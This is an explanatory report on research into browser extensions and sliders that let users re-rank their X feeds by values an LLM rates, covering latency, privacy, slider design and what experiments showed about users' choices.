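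Researchers can get around the shortage by inserting posts from elsewhere. In one of their rankings, Stray and colleagues replaced political posts with others from a pool they had collected from selected news organisations, civil society groups and politicians. This takes a lot more work. According to Piccardi and colleagues, access to enough posts can be very expensive, and the inserted posts need working buttons for likes and replies or they will disrupt the feed. Researchers can also borrow posts from another participant's feed, but they must then avoid revealing anything private.

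The posts X supplies may also change as people use the extension, because X keeps learning from their behaviour. People are less likely to like or answer posts that a negative weight has moved down the feed, so X may send fewer of them over time, which would strengthen the weight's effect. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that positive weights could lead X to send more of what the user has moved up. Neither effect is certain, since X may respond to the same behaviour in other ways.

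### Waiting for the feed

Alexandria's wait of five to ten seconds is long for a web page. Earlier research summarised by Piccardi and colleagues suggests that people tolerate waits of up to about two seconds well, that their attitudes get noticeably worse after four, and that they often give up or do something else at around ten, although some studies put that limit as high as twelve. Their own experiment on X added an average of about three seconds when the feed first loaded. Only 24 of the 1,256 participants mentioned the delay in a survey afterwards. More may have noticed it without saying so, but it evidently did not annoy many people.

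Delay is mainly a problem for the first batch of posts. Platforms normally load later posts in the background while the user is reading, so an extension can rate and sort them before the user reaches them. But when the user changes the weights, they are waiting to see the result. Alexandria then repeats the whole process, although if the model has already rated the posts on a value, changing that value's weight requires only multiplication and sorting.

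Small specialised classifiers are faster than LLMs but less flexible, because each one has to be trained for the quality it detects. An LLM can score posts from a definition alone, which is how Alexandria can offer 78 values without 78 separately trained models. Stray and colleagues gave their ranking software half a second to return an order, and it did so more than 95% of the time. Including the time needed to fetch the posts, users waited one to two seconds on most platforms. To keep one of the rankings within the limit, GPT-4o rated its pool of posts in advance, and a small specialised classifier ran while the user waited.

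### Privacy

An extension has to read a feed to re-order it. Alexandria sends each post to the researchers' server, which passes it to OpenAI for rating. Kolluri and colleagues note that most of the posts are already public, but they accept that sending them creates a privacy risk. Together, the posts in someone's feed can reveal more than any single post, for instance that the person is looking for a new job or has recently become ill. The weights may also be revealing. People whose posts are visible only to approved followers have not agreed to share them with another company.

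Alexandria offers some protection by replacing the user's X identity with a scrambled code before any data reaches the researchers' database. Kolluri and colleagues suggest a later version could run an LLM locally, so no posts would have to go to outside servers. Piccardi and colleagues also recommend doing the work in the browser where possible, but say large models may still require a server. For now, users who want accurate ratings on any value they choose will probably have to send their feed to an outside server.

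Over six months, the extension built by Stray and colleagues recorded 196 million posts and comments that participants saw in their feeds. The participants had agreed to this as part of a study overseen by a university ethics board. A commercial extension with the same access might not have such oversight.

### Phones

Extensions like these run in a desktop browser, but many people read social media mainly in a phone app. Piccardi and colleagues give several reasons why the same approach does not work in phone apps. Changing a platform's official app may break its terms of service. Many apps also use certificate pinning, which means they accept data only over a connection secured by the platform's own certificate, so other software cannot intercept the posts. App stores also do not allow people to distribute altered versions of the major apps.

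There are ways around this, but none of them is easy. A developer could write a new app that opens the platform's mobile website and re-orders the feed there. Android users can install such an app from outside the official store. On an iPhone, it would probably have to go through Apple's system for test versions, and Apple might reject it. A few mobile browsers have begun to support extensions, but this helps only people who are willing to give up the platform's own app.

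Someone who sets their weights on a laptop will therefore usually go back to X's own ranking when they pick up their phone. This weakens the effect of the weights and makes that effect harder to study, because a participant's opinion of the feed may rest partly on scrolling that the extension never touched. Researchers can ask participants to stay off their phones, or they can try to estimate how much participants used them. Kolluri and colleagues think open networks such as Bluesky and Mastodon are more promising, since the ranking there can take place on a server and the user's weights could apply on every device.

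## Designing the sliders: which values, what scale and what defaults

Users can only weight the values that the designers give a slider. The designers also choose each slider's name, range and starting position. Bad choices can leave users with a feed they did not intend, even if the software rates every post correctly.

### Gobo's filters

Gobo, a website that researchers at the MIT Media Lab launched in 2017, had sliders for the qualities of posts well before LLMs could rate them. Zuckerman (2017) explains in *Who filters your news?* that users linked their Twitter and Facebook accounts, and Gobo collected recent posts and ran them through filters for seriousness, rudeness, virality, gender and brands. Users could adjust the balance of men and women in the feed, or press a button that muted all men.

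Gobo's sliders hid posts instead of weighting them. *Gobo*, by Bhargava, Chung and colleagues, describes the 2019 version, in which the rudeness slider used Perspective, a tool that scores how toxic a text is. The user chose "more rude" or "less rude", and Gobo hid posts according to their scores. Under a rule like this, one quality cannot make up for another. A very funny post that is slightly too rude disappears, whereas with weights it might only drop a few places.

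The politics slider, by contrast, added posts, which re-ordering alone cannot do. Moving it from "my perspective" to "lots of perspectives" brought in stories from news outlets that the user probably did not read.

Users could also check what the sliders had done. Gobo marked each hidden post with the rule that hid it, and a "Why am I seeing this?" option showed how every rule applied to a post. Gobo also counted the hidden posts, according to the MIT Media Lab. These features were useful because, as Zuckerman admitted, the filters were inexact and did not always work as people expected.

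Bhargava and colleagues surveyed Gobo's more than 7,000 registered users and received 137 replies. About 65% of the respondents' biggest complaints about social media feeds concerned a lack of control. But people who sign up for a tool that offers control are likely to want it, so this is weak evidence about users in general. iDPI, the group that Zuckerman went on to lead, describes the original Gobo as essentially a tech demo in *Gobo 2.0* (2022), and plans a version that lets users prioritise posts as well as filter them.

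### An open library or a closed set

Gobo had eight rules in 2019. Alexandria has 78 values, and its designers meant the list to grow. Kolluri and colleagues started with six existing lists and cut them down in two stages:

| Original list | Values listed | Usable | Left after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rokeach's survey of human values | 36 | 32 | 22 |
| Values for recommender systems | 31 | 24 | 10 |
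| What Reddit users value in communities | 29 | 9 | 6 |
| Responses to tourism posts on Weibo | 28 | 24 | 23 |
| Hofstede's dimensions of national culture | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Maslow's hierarchy of needs | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 146 | 111 | 78 |

(The paper's text gives the starting total as 145, but the six counts add up to 146.)

A usable value had to pass three tests. It had to concern the content of a post, which ruled out "Control over your recommender". A reader had to be able to identify it from one post, which ruled out "Diversity of Content". And it could not depend too heavily on individual taste, which ruled out "Personal Preferences". The Reddit list lost the most values because much of it described features of whole communities, such as their size.

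The researchers then looked for duplicates. They collected about 480 posts from each of 100 users' feeds, had the LLM rate them on all 111 values, and calculated the correlation between each pair of values in a sample of those posts. Correlation is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall in perfect step and 0 when they have no such relationship. If a pair had a correlation of 0.6 or more, the researchers kept the first value and dropped the second. For instance, they kept "Cheerful" and dropped "Happiness".

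This method is quick and works for any list, but it merges values that appear together, even if they mean different things. The result can also depend on the order of the list. Suppose A overlaps with B, and B with C, but A and C are fairly distinct. If A comes first, it replaces B and C survives, but if B comes first, it replaces both A and C. Kolluri and colleagues accept that the method may merge values that some people would keep apart, and describe the threshold as a trade-off between precision and a list short enough to manage.

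Jahanbakhsh and colleagues instead used Schwartz's values, which form a closed set. His theory, first published in 1992, defines basic values as broad goals that guide people's lives across many situations. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues divided the original 10 values into 19 and tested the new set on 6,059 people in 10 countries.

The theory arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as caring and dependability, have similar motives, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. There are two main oppositions. Self-enhancement, which includes achievement and power, is opposite self-transcendence, which covers concern for other people and for nature. Openness to change is opposite conservation, which includes tradition, security and conformity. Schwartz (2022) describes some more specific conflicts, such as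 the one between tradition and hedonism, as nearly universal.

The number of values is partly a matter of choice, because the theory treats values as a continuous circle, like a colour wheel. Schwartz and colleagues say researchers can merge neighbouring values into the original 10 or into four broad groups. The boundaries between the groups are not clear-cut either. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues list hedonism under openness to change, while the chapter *Schwartz Value Theory* puts it under self-enhancement.

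But finer divisions can be useful. In a study of Italy, Spain and Germany that Schwartz and colleagues cite, people who valued the security of society were more likely to think that immigration had negative consequences, while valuing one's own security did not predict this view. A user might likewise want to see less about threats to the nation but still want advice on home security, which a single "Security" slider would not allow.

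Jahanbakhsh and colleagues see the circle as an advantage over Alexandria, which does not record which values conflict. Their ranking formula doesn't use the circle, though. Each value is a separate term in the sum, so a user can set two opposing values to 1. This may be reasonable, because the circle describes people's motives and a single post can express opposing values. A nurse's post about winning an award for patient care could rate highly for both "Achievement" and "Caring". The theory's main practical benefit is a short list of values that covers a wide range of motives.

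Short lists leave out values that some users want. Schwartz's set has no slider for humour, so a user who wants jokes would have to try "Pleasure", which might also bring up posts about food and holidays. Alexandria has "Adding humor", but even the full library lacks values connected with wealth or with being queer, which some people asked for after trying one of its source lists. Kolluri and colleagues suggest letting users and communities propose their own values. Somebody would then have to review the proposals, decide which to merge, and settle disputes about definitions.

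### Names, definitions and topics

Schwartz's terms suit psychologists better than people adjusting a feed. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues consulted a cultural psychologist and renamed 12 of the 19 values. "Face" became "Reputation", "Hedonism" became "Pleasure" and "Rule conformity" became "Lawfulness". They also changed the name of the "Conservation" group, which readers might think is about wildlife, to "Stability".

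Plain names can mislead too. "Respect" replaced "Interpersonal conformity", which means avoiding upsetting or harming other people, but a user might expect posts about respecting one's elders. The self-enhancement group, which contains power, wealth and reputation, became "Personal Growth", which is more likely to suggest meditation or learning a language.

Definitions can prevent such misunderstandings if users read them. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues put one beside each slider in a tooltip, a small explanatory box. Some were less useful than others, such as the definition of "Pleasure" as "Hedonism", a more technical word.

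Kolluri and colleagues kept the original wording where they could, to preserve what each list's creators meant. As a result, Alexandria defines "Individualism" as "The degree to which individuals are integrated into groups", which sounds more like its opposite. Even the researchers could lose track of the names. Their imaginary user, Tina, turns "Achievement" down because she is tired of people's boasts, but the finished library has no value with that name. The closest is probably "A sense of accomplishment".

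Some values are also hard to tell apart from topics. "National security" and "Environmental sustainability" could both be newspaper sections, but a post mocking recycling should get a low rating for "Environmental sustainability" even though it is about the environment.

Users do not always separate values from topics. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 13 people to think aloud while they used the sliders, and many started with a topic in mind. One wanted posts about AI and turned up "Achievement" to get them. This also brought up posts about a motivational speaker. The participant liked the speaker, but someone who wanted only AI news might not have wanted those posts. Kolluri and colleagues allow both abstract and more concrete values, but warn that without a clear boundary, a library of values could become a set of ordinary topic filters.

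### The scale and its zero

Alexandria keeps separate lists of values to up-rank and values to down-rank, and gives each listed value a strength from 0.1 to 1. The remaining values are in a third list and have no effect. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues use one slider per value, which runs from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.25 and starts at 0.

Separate lists suit a large library, because users can see the few values they have set without searching through 78 sliders. They also make users choose "more" or "less" before setting a strength. A single slider shows the whole range and lets users change "more" to "less" in one movement, but it takes up space even when they have no opinion about the value.

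The smallest positive weight also affects how much a low-priority value can change the ranking. In Alexandria, a post can score at most 2 for a value, so a value weighted 0.1 can add no more than 0.2 to the post's total, while even a weak expression of a value weighted 1 adds 1. The lower-weighted value therefore works mostly as a tie-breaker. On the other system's scale of 0 to 6, a value with the smallest positive weight can add 1.5, which is more than a weak expression of a value weighted 1 adds.

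A weight of zero means that the ranking ignores the value, but users could easily misread it as "none" or "a moderate amount". Someone who sets "Achievement" to 0 may still see a lot of promotion announcements, because those posts can reach the top for other reasons. To see fewer of them, the user would need to set a negative weight.

When every slider in Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' system is at 0, all posts tie and stay in X's order, so users who do nothing keep the feed they had before. This default is cautious, but it gives the first movement of a slider an unusually large effect. Moving one slider from 0 to 0.25 puts every post that expresses that value above every post that does not, and moving it further has no effect until the user moves the slider for another value.

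A designer could make the change more gradual by keeping engagement in the formula. Suppose one post has an engagement score of 5 and no humour, while another has an engagement score of 3 and a humour rating of 4. With engagement weighted at 1, the first post scores 5 and the second scores 3 + 4w, where w is the weight on humour. The second ranks higher only when w is above 0.5, so "a little more humour" and "much more humour" would produce different feeds. The drawback is that the platform's predictions would still have some influence even when the user wanted none.

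### Why equal settings have unequal effects

Two sliders in the same position can affect a feed very differently if one value is much more common than the other. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that novelty and pleasure were the most common values on X. In an invented example, the user sees the top 20 posts from an inventory of 200. Eighty posts express "Pleasure" and four express "Humility", each rated 4. No post expresses both, and X's order mixes them evenly.

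| Setting, with all other sliders at 0 | "Pleasure" posts in the top 20 | "Humility" posts in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both at 0 | 8 | 0 or 1 |
| "Pleasure" at 1 | 20 | 0 |
| "Pleasure" at −1 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| "Humility" at 1 | 6 or 7 | 4 |
| "Humility" at −1 | 8 | 0 |
| Both at 1 | 19 | 1 |

The "Pleasure" slider can fill the screen with posts expressing that value or remove them all. The "Humility" slider can add only about four posts, and turning it down does almost nothing because the feed had few such posts to begin with. Setting both sliders to 1 produces 19 posts of one kind and one of the other, rather than the balanced feed a user might expect.

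A slider's effect also depends on how much the ratings for its value vary between posts. If every post were rated 4 for "Pleasure", the slider would add the same amount to every score and leave the order unchanged.

One possible remedy is to rescale the ratings by dividing each one by the standard deviation of that value's ratings, a measure of how widely they vary. In the example, the standard deviation is about 1.96 for "Pleasure" and 0.56 for "Humility", so a rating of 4 would be worth about 2.0 points for "Pleasure" and 7.1 for "Humility". With both sliders at 1, the four humble posts would come first, followed by 16 pleasant ones.

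That may be closer to what the user wanted, but it creates a new problem. A rating of 2 for "Humility" would be worth about 3.6 points, while the highest rating for "Pleasure" would be worth only 3.1. A post with a faint trace of humility would therefore rank above the most enjoyable post in the feed. If the model had detected that trace by mistake, rescaling would move the misrated post to the top.

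The standard deviation would also fluctuate if the software calculated it separately for each batch of 70 posts, and it would be zero for any value missing from a batch. A large fixed sample of posts would give steadier results, though it might not resemble a particular user's feed. Both Alexandria and the system by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues use the unadjusted ratings, which at least makes the scores easy to explain.

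Overlapping values cause a different imbalance, because the formula counts the same quality twice. Alexandria still has some similar values after merging, including "Knowledge, informativeness" and "Adding factual information". If a user sets both to 0.5 and humour to 0.8, an explainer rated 2 on both informative values scores 2, the same as if one of those sliders were at its maximum and the other at zero. It ranks above a joke rated 2 for humour, which scores 1.6. If the user had set only one of the informative values, the explainer would score 1 and rank below the joke.

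Schwartz's set has the same problem. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues hand-rated a post about a White House programme for research on women's health, giving it 5 for "Responsibility", 4 for "Caring", 5 for "Equality" and 3 for "Tolerance". If a user sets all four weights to 1, the post gets 17 points, while a post that expresses only "Novelty" can get at most 6 at the same weight. A group of values can therefore have more influence if the designer divides it more finely.

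Averaging the ratings of overlapping values would fix the double counting, but the designer would have to decide which values overlap. A lower merging threshold would also help, though it would remove some distinctions that users may care about. The designer could also show the four broad groups first and let users open them to adjust individual values.

### The first few minutes

Alexandria starts with five of its 78 values, because few people would want to read 78 definitions before looking at their feed. The five are "A World at Peace", "Education and Entertainment", "Knowledge, Informativeness", "Appreciation" and "Collectivism", and the user can up-rank, down-rank or skip each one. To choose them, Kolluri and colleagues converted each value's name and definition into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. They grouped the embeddings into five clusters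 and took the value nearest the centre of each.

The extension then suggests ten more values. It averages the embeddings of the values the user has set, counting down-ranked values as negative, and offers the values whose embeddings are most similar to the result. Someone who up-ranks "Knowledge, Informativeness" is therefore likely to see suggestions with similar meanings, and accepting several of them leads to the double counting described above. The method is also less helpful for finding values to down-rank, because down-ranking one makes similar values less likely to appear, even though the user may want to down-rank those too.

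The starting values seem to affect what people choose. Among 44 people who used the full library in an experiment, 77% set a weight for "Collectivism", one of the five starting values, compared with 45% for "Individualism", which was not. About 80% set a weight for "A World at Peace", but they split almost evenly between wanting more of it and wanting less. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of starting values may have influenced users, at least in a short experiment.

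A designer could instead fill in the weights in advance. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues did this in their first experiment with a 57-question survey of personal values, which is long for someone opening an app. They also mention learning the weights from past behaviour. That would take no effort from the user, but it would bring back the reliance on clicks that the sliders were supposed to reduce.

A live preview lets people learn what a slider does by trying it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues put the sliders next to the feed, so users could move "Tradition" and immediately see which posts rose. This can reveal a misunderstanding that a definition would not. However, several people in the think-aloud study still struggled to predict what a slider would do. The researchers suggest explaining the settings with example posts. They also propose a button for saying that a post "aligns with my values",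 which would let people adjust their weights gradually without going back to all 19 sliders.

### What a weighted sum cannot express

Users can't express some reasonable preferences with sliders. Tina, the imaginary Alexandria user, wants a mix of happy and dark humour, so she keeps "Adding humor" at 1 and lowers "Cheerful" to 0.5. A cheerful joke rated 2 on both values now scores 3, and an equally funny dark joke rated 0 on "Cheerful" scores 2. Cheerful jokes like this one therefore still rank first. Setting "Cheerful" to 0 would stop favouring either kind, but it would not guarantee a mix, because the formula scores each post independently of the others.

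The formula also cannot apply a value only in certain circumstances. A user who wants "caring, but only in political posts" would need a positive weight on "Caring" to rank caring political posts above other political posts, but a weight of zero to leave the order of gardening posts unchanged. Adding a slider for politics would not help, because it would move all political posts by the same amount.

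The software could solve this by multiplying the two ratings and giving the result its own weight, so that caring counted only when a post was also political. But 19 values make 171 pairs, and 78 make 3,003, far too many for separate sliders. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest letting users combine values with "and" and "or", or describe what they want in ordinary language. They warn that more complex formulas would be harder to interpret.

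Ready-made combinations of values would be simpler to use than individual sliders. *Aligning Social Media Feed Rankings with Users’ Values*, a poster by Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues about an earlier stage of the work, proposed clusters that users could choose with one click, such as "Pleasure, enjoying life" or "Creativity, egalitarianism, harmony". But someone who wants creativity without harmony would have to go back to the sliders.

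Preferences for moderate amounts and absolute limits are also hard to express with weights. A user can't ask for a little sarcasm but not a lot, because a weight makes every extra point of sarcasm either raise a post's score or lower it. A negative weight also doesn't guarantee that unwanted content will stay away from the top of the feed. With humour at 1 and offensive content at −1, a very funny and mildly offensive joke scores 2 − 1 = 1 and ranks above every harmless post that isn't funny. A filter like Gobo's would work better for someone who never wants to see such jokes, and a designer can offer both filters and weights.

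## Experiments with value sliders: what people choose and whether they see a difference

Three controlled experiments have tested value weights on people's own X feeds. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ran two of them to test whether people can see the effect of the weights. Kolluri and colleagues ran the third, which recorded what people chose when they had either all of Alexandria's library of values or only part of it. None of them produced a satisfaction score.

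### Recognising a feed ranked by one value

In March 2025, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited 194 American X users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. After they excluded people who failed attention checks or did not finish, 141 remained. The researchers took the weights from participants' answers to the 57-question survey of personal values, so participants did not set any sliders in this experiment.

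Each participant then went through four rounds. In the first, the software gave the participant's most important value a weight of 1 and every other value a weight of 0. The participant then tried to tell the top 20 posts ranked by these weights from the top 20 in X's order, with neither list labeled. Each later round used the participant's next most important value and new posts. The software skipped any value that no available post expressed.

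Participants chose the right feed in 76.1% of the 564 trials. Of the 141 participants, 52 (36.8%) were right in all four of their trials, compared with the one in 16 (6.25%) expected from guessing. Some correct answers were lucky guesses. If participants guessed whenever they saw no difference, and were right half the time, they recognised the feed in about 52% of trials.

The results varied a lot between values. These are eight of the 19:

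| Value | Trials | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 39 | 89.7% | 79.5–97.4% |
| Universal concern (equality and justice) | 55 | 89.1% | 81.8–96.4% |
| Achievement | 30 | 86.7% | 73.3–96.7% |
| Societal security | 45 | 75.6% | 62.2–86.7% |
| Self-directed thoughts | 84 | 72.6% | 63.1–81.0% |
| Hedonism (pleasure) | 39 | 69.2% | 53.8–82.1% |
| Self-directed actions | 71 | 62.0% | 50.7–73.2% |
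| Interpersonal conformity (not upsetting others) | 17 | 47.1% | 23.5–70.6% |

Some of the 19 figures come from very few trials. The 47.1% for "Interpersonal conformity" is eight correct answers out of 17, so the true rate could be well above chance. The perfect score for "Dominance" comes from only four trials, and the 90% for "Preservation of nature" comes from ten. The differences between the larger groups are more reliable. Participants scored almost 28 percentage points higher on "Caring" than on "Self-directed actions", and the two intervals do not overlap.

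Overall accuracy depends on which values the participants held. The two self-direction values made up 155 of the 564 trials, and participants got about 68% of those right, compared with 79% of the rest. A group that cared less about self-direction would probably have scored higher.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the differences. One is that "Caring" is easier to understand than "Self-directed actions". The other is that X's ranking may already favour some values, so ranking by them changes the feed less. Some evidence supports the second reason. The researchers measured how strongly X's feeds expressed each value, giving more weight to posts near the top. Out of a maximum of about 42, pleasure scored 8.9 and novelty 7.1, while values with a social focus averaged 1.6. Participants recognised feeds ranked by pleasure or novelty at below-average rates.

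### Recognising a feed after setting the sliders

In the second experiment, in July 2025, 250 people set the weights themselves. Everyone saw all 19 sliders beside a live feed, but the researchers randomly limited each person to moving one, two, three, four, five or all 19 of them. Participants then tried to pick the feed that followed their settings in four rounds with new posts.

They were right 63.4% of the time overall. People who had changed one slider were right in 72.6% of trials, and people who had changed more than one were right in 61.5%. With the same correction for guessing, that means they recognised the feed in about 45% and 23% of trials.

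Most of the drop came between one slider and several. Adding more sliders after that made no clear difference, and a test for a steady decline was not significant (p = 0.14). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues then compared one slider with more than one and found a significant difference (p = 0.02). They chose this comparison after seeing the results, which normally makes a finding less convincing, but an earlier pilot with 150 people had shown the same pattern. The difference also held when they compared people by the limit they had been given instead of the number of sliders they had moved (p = 0.03). Because the limits were random, the drop is unlikely to be due to the kind of person who likes to change many settings.

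The researchers think people find several values harder to keep in mind, especially when each affects the feed to a different degree. The scoring formula probably adds to the difficulty. When several values have positive weights, posts can reach the top for different reasons, so no single quality stands out.

Another possibility is that X's order already reflects some of what people want. To test this, the researchers had 69 new participants compare their value-ranked feed with the same posts in random order. Those who could set all 19 sliders were right 69.4% of the time, compared with 61.0% against X's order in the main experiment. Those with one slider were right 71.1% of the time, about the same as before. This fits the idea that X's feed is a harder comparison, but only 37 of the new participants had all the sliders, so the improvement could be due to chance.

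Even with one slider, participants did slightly worse than in the first experiment. One likely reason is that they could now turn a value down, and anyone who turned down a rare value had to choose between two nearly identical feeds.

### Whether more sliders take more effort

After setting their sliders, participants rated on a seven-point scale how hard they had worked and how mentally demanding the controls were. People with one slider reported the least effort, with an average of 1.42, but the six groups did not differ significantly.

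This is weak evidence that extra sliders have no drawbacks, because each group had only about 42 people. If answers in the other groups varied as much as in the one-slider group, the tests would usually not have detected a difference smaller than about one point.

The limits also did not shorten the list, so someone who could move only one slider still had to look through all 19 to choose it. The experiment therefore can't show whether an interface with only five sliders would be easier to use. One participant complained that it was difficult "to have to choose only two max", while another, who could move all the sliders, felt there were too many options.

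### How people set all 19 sliders

Among the 47 people who could move every slider, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that settings only loosely matched answers to the survey of personal values. The correlation was positive for 44 of the 47 and averaged 0.39, which means that differences in how much people cared about the values accounted for only about 15% of the variation in their weights. Even this may overstate the link, because participants filled in the survey shortly before they set the sliders, so their answers were fresh in their minds.

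People can have good reasons to set a slider differently from their own values. One of the 13 people who thought aloud while using the sliders cared about nature but turned "Connection to nature" down, because they expected X users to amplify the worst posts in any discussion of it. This participant said they would want to see the subject if people on X could understand it. A system that set the weights from a survey of this person's values would have got that slider wrong.

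The settings changed the feeds a great deal. The researchers compared 188 re-ranked feeds with X's order using Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of posts are in the same order in both feeds. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average was 0.06, which means that, ignoring ties, about 53% of pairs were in the same order, compared with 50% expected from a random shuffle. Individual feeds ranged from −0.57 to 0.67.

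The low correlation doesn't establish Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' conclusion that current algorithms fail to reflect the values users want to see. Their formula leaves out predicted engagement, so it could produce a very different order even for someone who was happy with X's. The comparison also covers only how X ordered the posts, not how it chose which ones were available. The result does show that people can change their feeds drastically with sliders. Even so, the change can be hard to identify, since people with all 19 sliders picked out their own feed only 61.0% of the time.

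The new feeds contained more posts about the welfare of others. On the researchers' measure of strength, self-transcendence values, such as caring and tolerance, rose by an average of 4.5 points, and openness values rose by 3.8. Self-enhancement values, which include achievement, and conservation values, which include tradition, each rose by 1.3. All four groups could rise at once because posts that expressed no values moved down, so the small rise in self-enhancement doesn't mean that people asked for more posts about success.

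### Choosing from a library of 78 values

Kolluri and colleagues gave 44 people the full Alexandria library and 213 people just one of the six lists it was built from, which had between six and 32 values each. Participants, again American X users from Prolific, had ten minutes to adjust the weights and look at their feeds after the first re-ranking.

Participants re-ranked their feeds 6.8 times on average, about as often with the full library (6.5) as with the single lists (6.9). Those with the full library weighted 48.9% of the values, or about 38 each, though the number varied widely. With so many active weights, changing one usually has little effect on the order.

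The following table shows what the 44 people with the full library wanted for some of the values:

| Value | Wanted more | Wanted less | Set no weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 25 | 8 | 11 |
| Cheerful | 22 | 2 | 20 |
| Adding humor | 22 | 2 | 20 |
| A sense of accomplishment | 15 | 11 | 18 |
| Masculinity | 6 | 15 | 23 |
| Restraint | 2 | 14 | 28 |
| Spam, Reposts, Bots | 4 | 19 | 21 |

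Some of these choices are puzzling. Eight people asked for less "Usefulness" and four asked for more spam. Someone who opens X only for fun might want fewer useful posts, but other participants may have misread a definition or moved a slider just to see what would happen.

People mostly agreed about humour. Half wanted more of it, and only two wanted less. Humour's average weight was 0.45, close to the 0.47 for "Cheerful". Among people who had only the Weibo list, which includes humour, the average was 0.72.

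Humour is missing, apparently by mistake, from the paper's table of 16 values that people consistently wanted more or less of in both conditions. According to the text, no value on the Weibo list had an average weight significantly different from zero, but the appendix gives humour, one of those values, an average of 0.72 with a margin of 0.17.

Achievement was much more divisive. For Alexandria's closest value, "A sense of accomplishment", 15 people wanted more and 11 wanted less, so any single default would be wrong for many users. "Masculinity", which the library defines as a preference for "achievement, assertiveness, and material success", was much less popular. People may have disliked the assertiveness, the materialism or simply the name.

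The experiments by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues provide less evidence about either quality. Participants recognised feeds ranked by pleasure, the closest value to humour in the system, in 27 of 39 trials, and feeds ranked by achievement in 26 of 30. But the 30 people in the achievement trials had achievement among their most important values, so the result does not show how many users would lower its weight.

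### Whether a longer list lets people be more precise

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the full library helps people express more precisely what they want. The average weights of 18 values differed significantly between the full library and the single lists, and 17 of them were closer to zero in the full library. The researchers suggest that people with more choice replaced broad values with more specific ones. For example, the average weight of "Equality" fell from 0.50 to 0.07, and they think "Broadminded" or "Care, compassion, empathy" may have taken its place.

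Their own figures for "Equality" suggest a different explanation. Of the 44 people with the full library, 29 gave it a weight, but 16 wanted more of it and 13 wanted less, so the positive and negative weights nearly cancelled out. "A World at Peace" fell from 0.62 to −0.02 in the same way. Replacement is more plausible for humour, because few people gave it a negative weight but 20 gave it no weight at all. Some of them may have used "Cheerful" instead.

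There is better evidence that a longer list fills gaps. In 84 responses, people with a single list named a value they had wanted but could not find. Two coders independently checked whether the full library had an equivalent, and both found one in 55 cases. The coders agreed only moderately, but 55 is a cautious figure because it counts only the cases where both found a match.

### The missing satisfaction score

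Kolluri and colleagues write in their paper's appendix that their evaluation measured "overall satisfaction". But in the final questionnaire of the 257-person experiment, they asked only which values were missing, whether there had been any bugs and whether participants had other comments. They asked about satisfaction in separate interviews with 12 people. The paper also describes Tina, an imaginary user who is satisfied with her settings after a week.

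The number of re-rankings doesn't show how satisfied people were. Someone who re-ranked their feed seven times may have enjoyed experimenting, or disliked each result and tried again. They may also have been doing what they thought the researchers were paying them to do. The experiments by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues don't show satisfaction either, since a person can recognise a feed without liking it.

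### Earlier experiments with film recommendations

In 2015, GroupLens, the research group behind the film website MovieLens, published two experiments that compared user-controlled recommendations on the site with ordinary ones.

In GroupLens' *Putting Users in Control of Their Recommendations*, Harper, Xu and colleagues let users adjust how popular their recommended films were. Users said the adjusted lists fitted their preferences better than the originals and were more helpful for finding films. Most wanted more popular films, a minority wanted more obscure ones, and some wanted no change.

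This comparison favours user control, and the X experiments have none like it. But people were judging lists they had adjusted themselves, so they may have been generous. Popularity is also much simpler than "Caring" or "Achievement", because a website can count it without using a model to interpret anything.

The other experiment let users change the whole algorithm. In *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms*, Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues followed 3,005 existing MovieLens users for up to five months. Each user started with one of three randomly assigned algorithms and could switch at any time from a menu. The algorithms had names from role-playing games so that users would not know exactly what they were. The "Warrior" recommended films based on their similarity to others the user had rated. The "Wizard" used broader patterns in everyone's ratings. The "Peasant" did not offer personal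 recommendations, and users could see this in its description. Users could also switch to a fourth algorithm, the "Bard", which relied on groups of films they had chosen.

About a quarter of the users (748) switched at least once, and 539 of them settled on a different algorithm from the one they started with. The Wizard was the most popular final choice, followed fairly closely by the Warrior. Far fewer users settled on the Peasant, but its description may have put people off before they had seen many of its recommendations.

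Most people who switched did so a few times early on, then left the setting alone. The median was three changes, enough to try the alternatives and return to a favourite. One user made 7,296 changes, well over half of all changes in the experiment.

People who switched were also more likely to come back. Among users with at least a month of data, 83.4% of those who had switched signed in again a week or more later, compared with 54.5% of those who had not. Ekstrand and colleagues caution that more active users may be more interested in such a feature. They inferred satisfaction from people's choices rather than surveying them. That is reasonable when someone has tried several algorithms and kept one, but it gives little evidence of how satisfied the three-quarters who never switched were.

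### What one paid session can show

The X experiments are good tests of whether the controls can work. Participants used their own feeds, and the comparisons were unlabelled, so it was hard for them to pick the value-ranked feed just because they approved of the idea. But participants were looking for a difference between two feeds shown side by side, and they were offered a bonus for getting every answer right. People scrolling through a single feed at home would probably notice less.

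The experiments also can't show how many people would use sliders voluntarily, because participants had agreed to install an extension and were paid about $5 to follow the instructions. On MovieLens, where users weren't paid to try the menu, most never changed the algorithm.

The average settings may not apply to other users. All the participants lived in the United States. In the second experiment by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 52.2% were Democrats and only 12.4% were Republicans, although the researchers had tried to recruit across the political spectrum. Another group might have asked for less "Equality" and more "Tradition". Random assignment allows a fair comparison between one slider and several, but it does not make the group representative.

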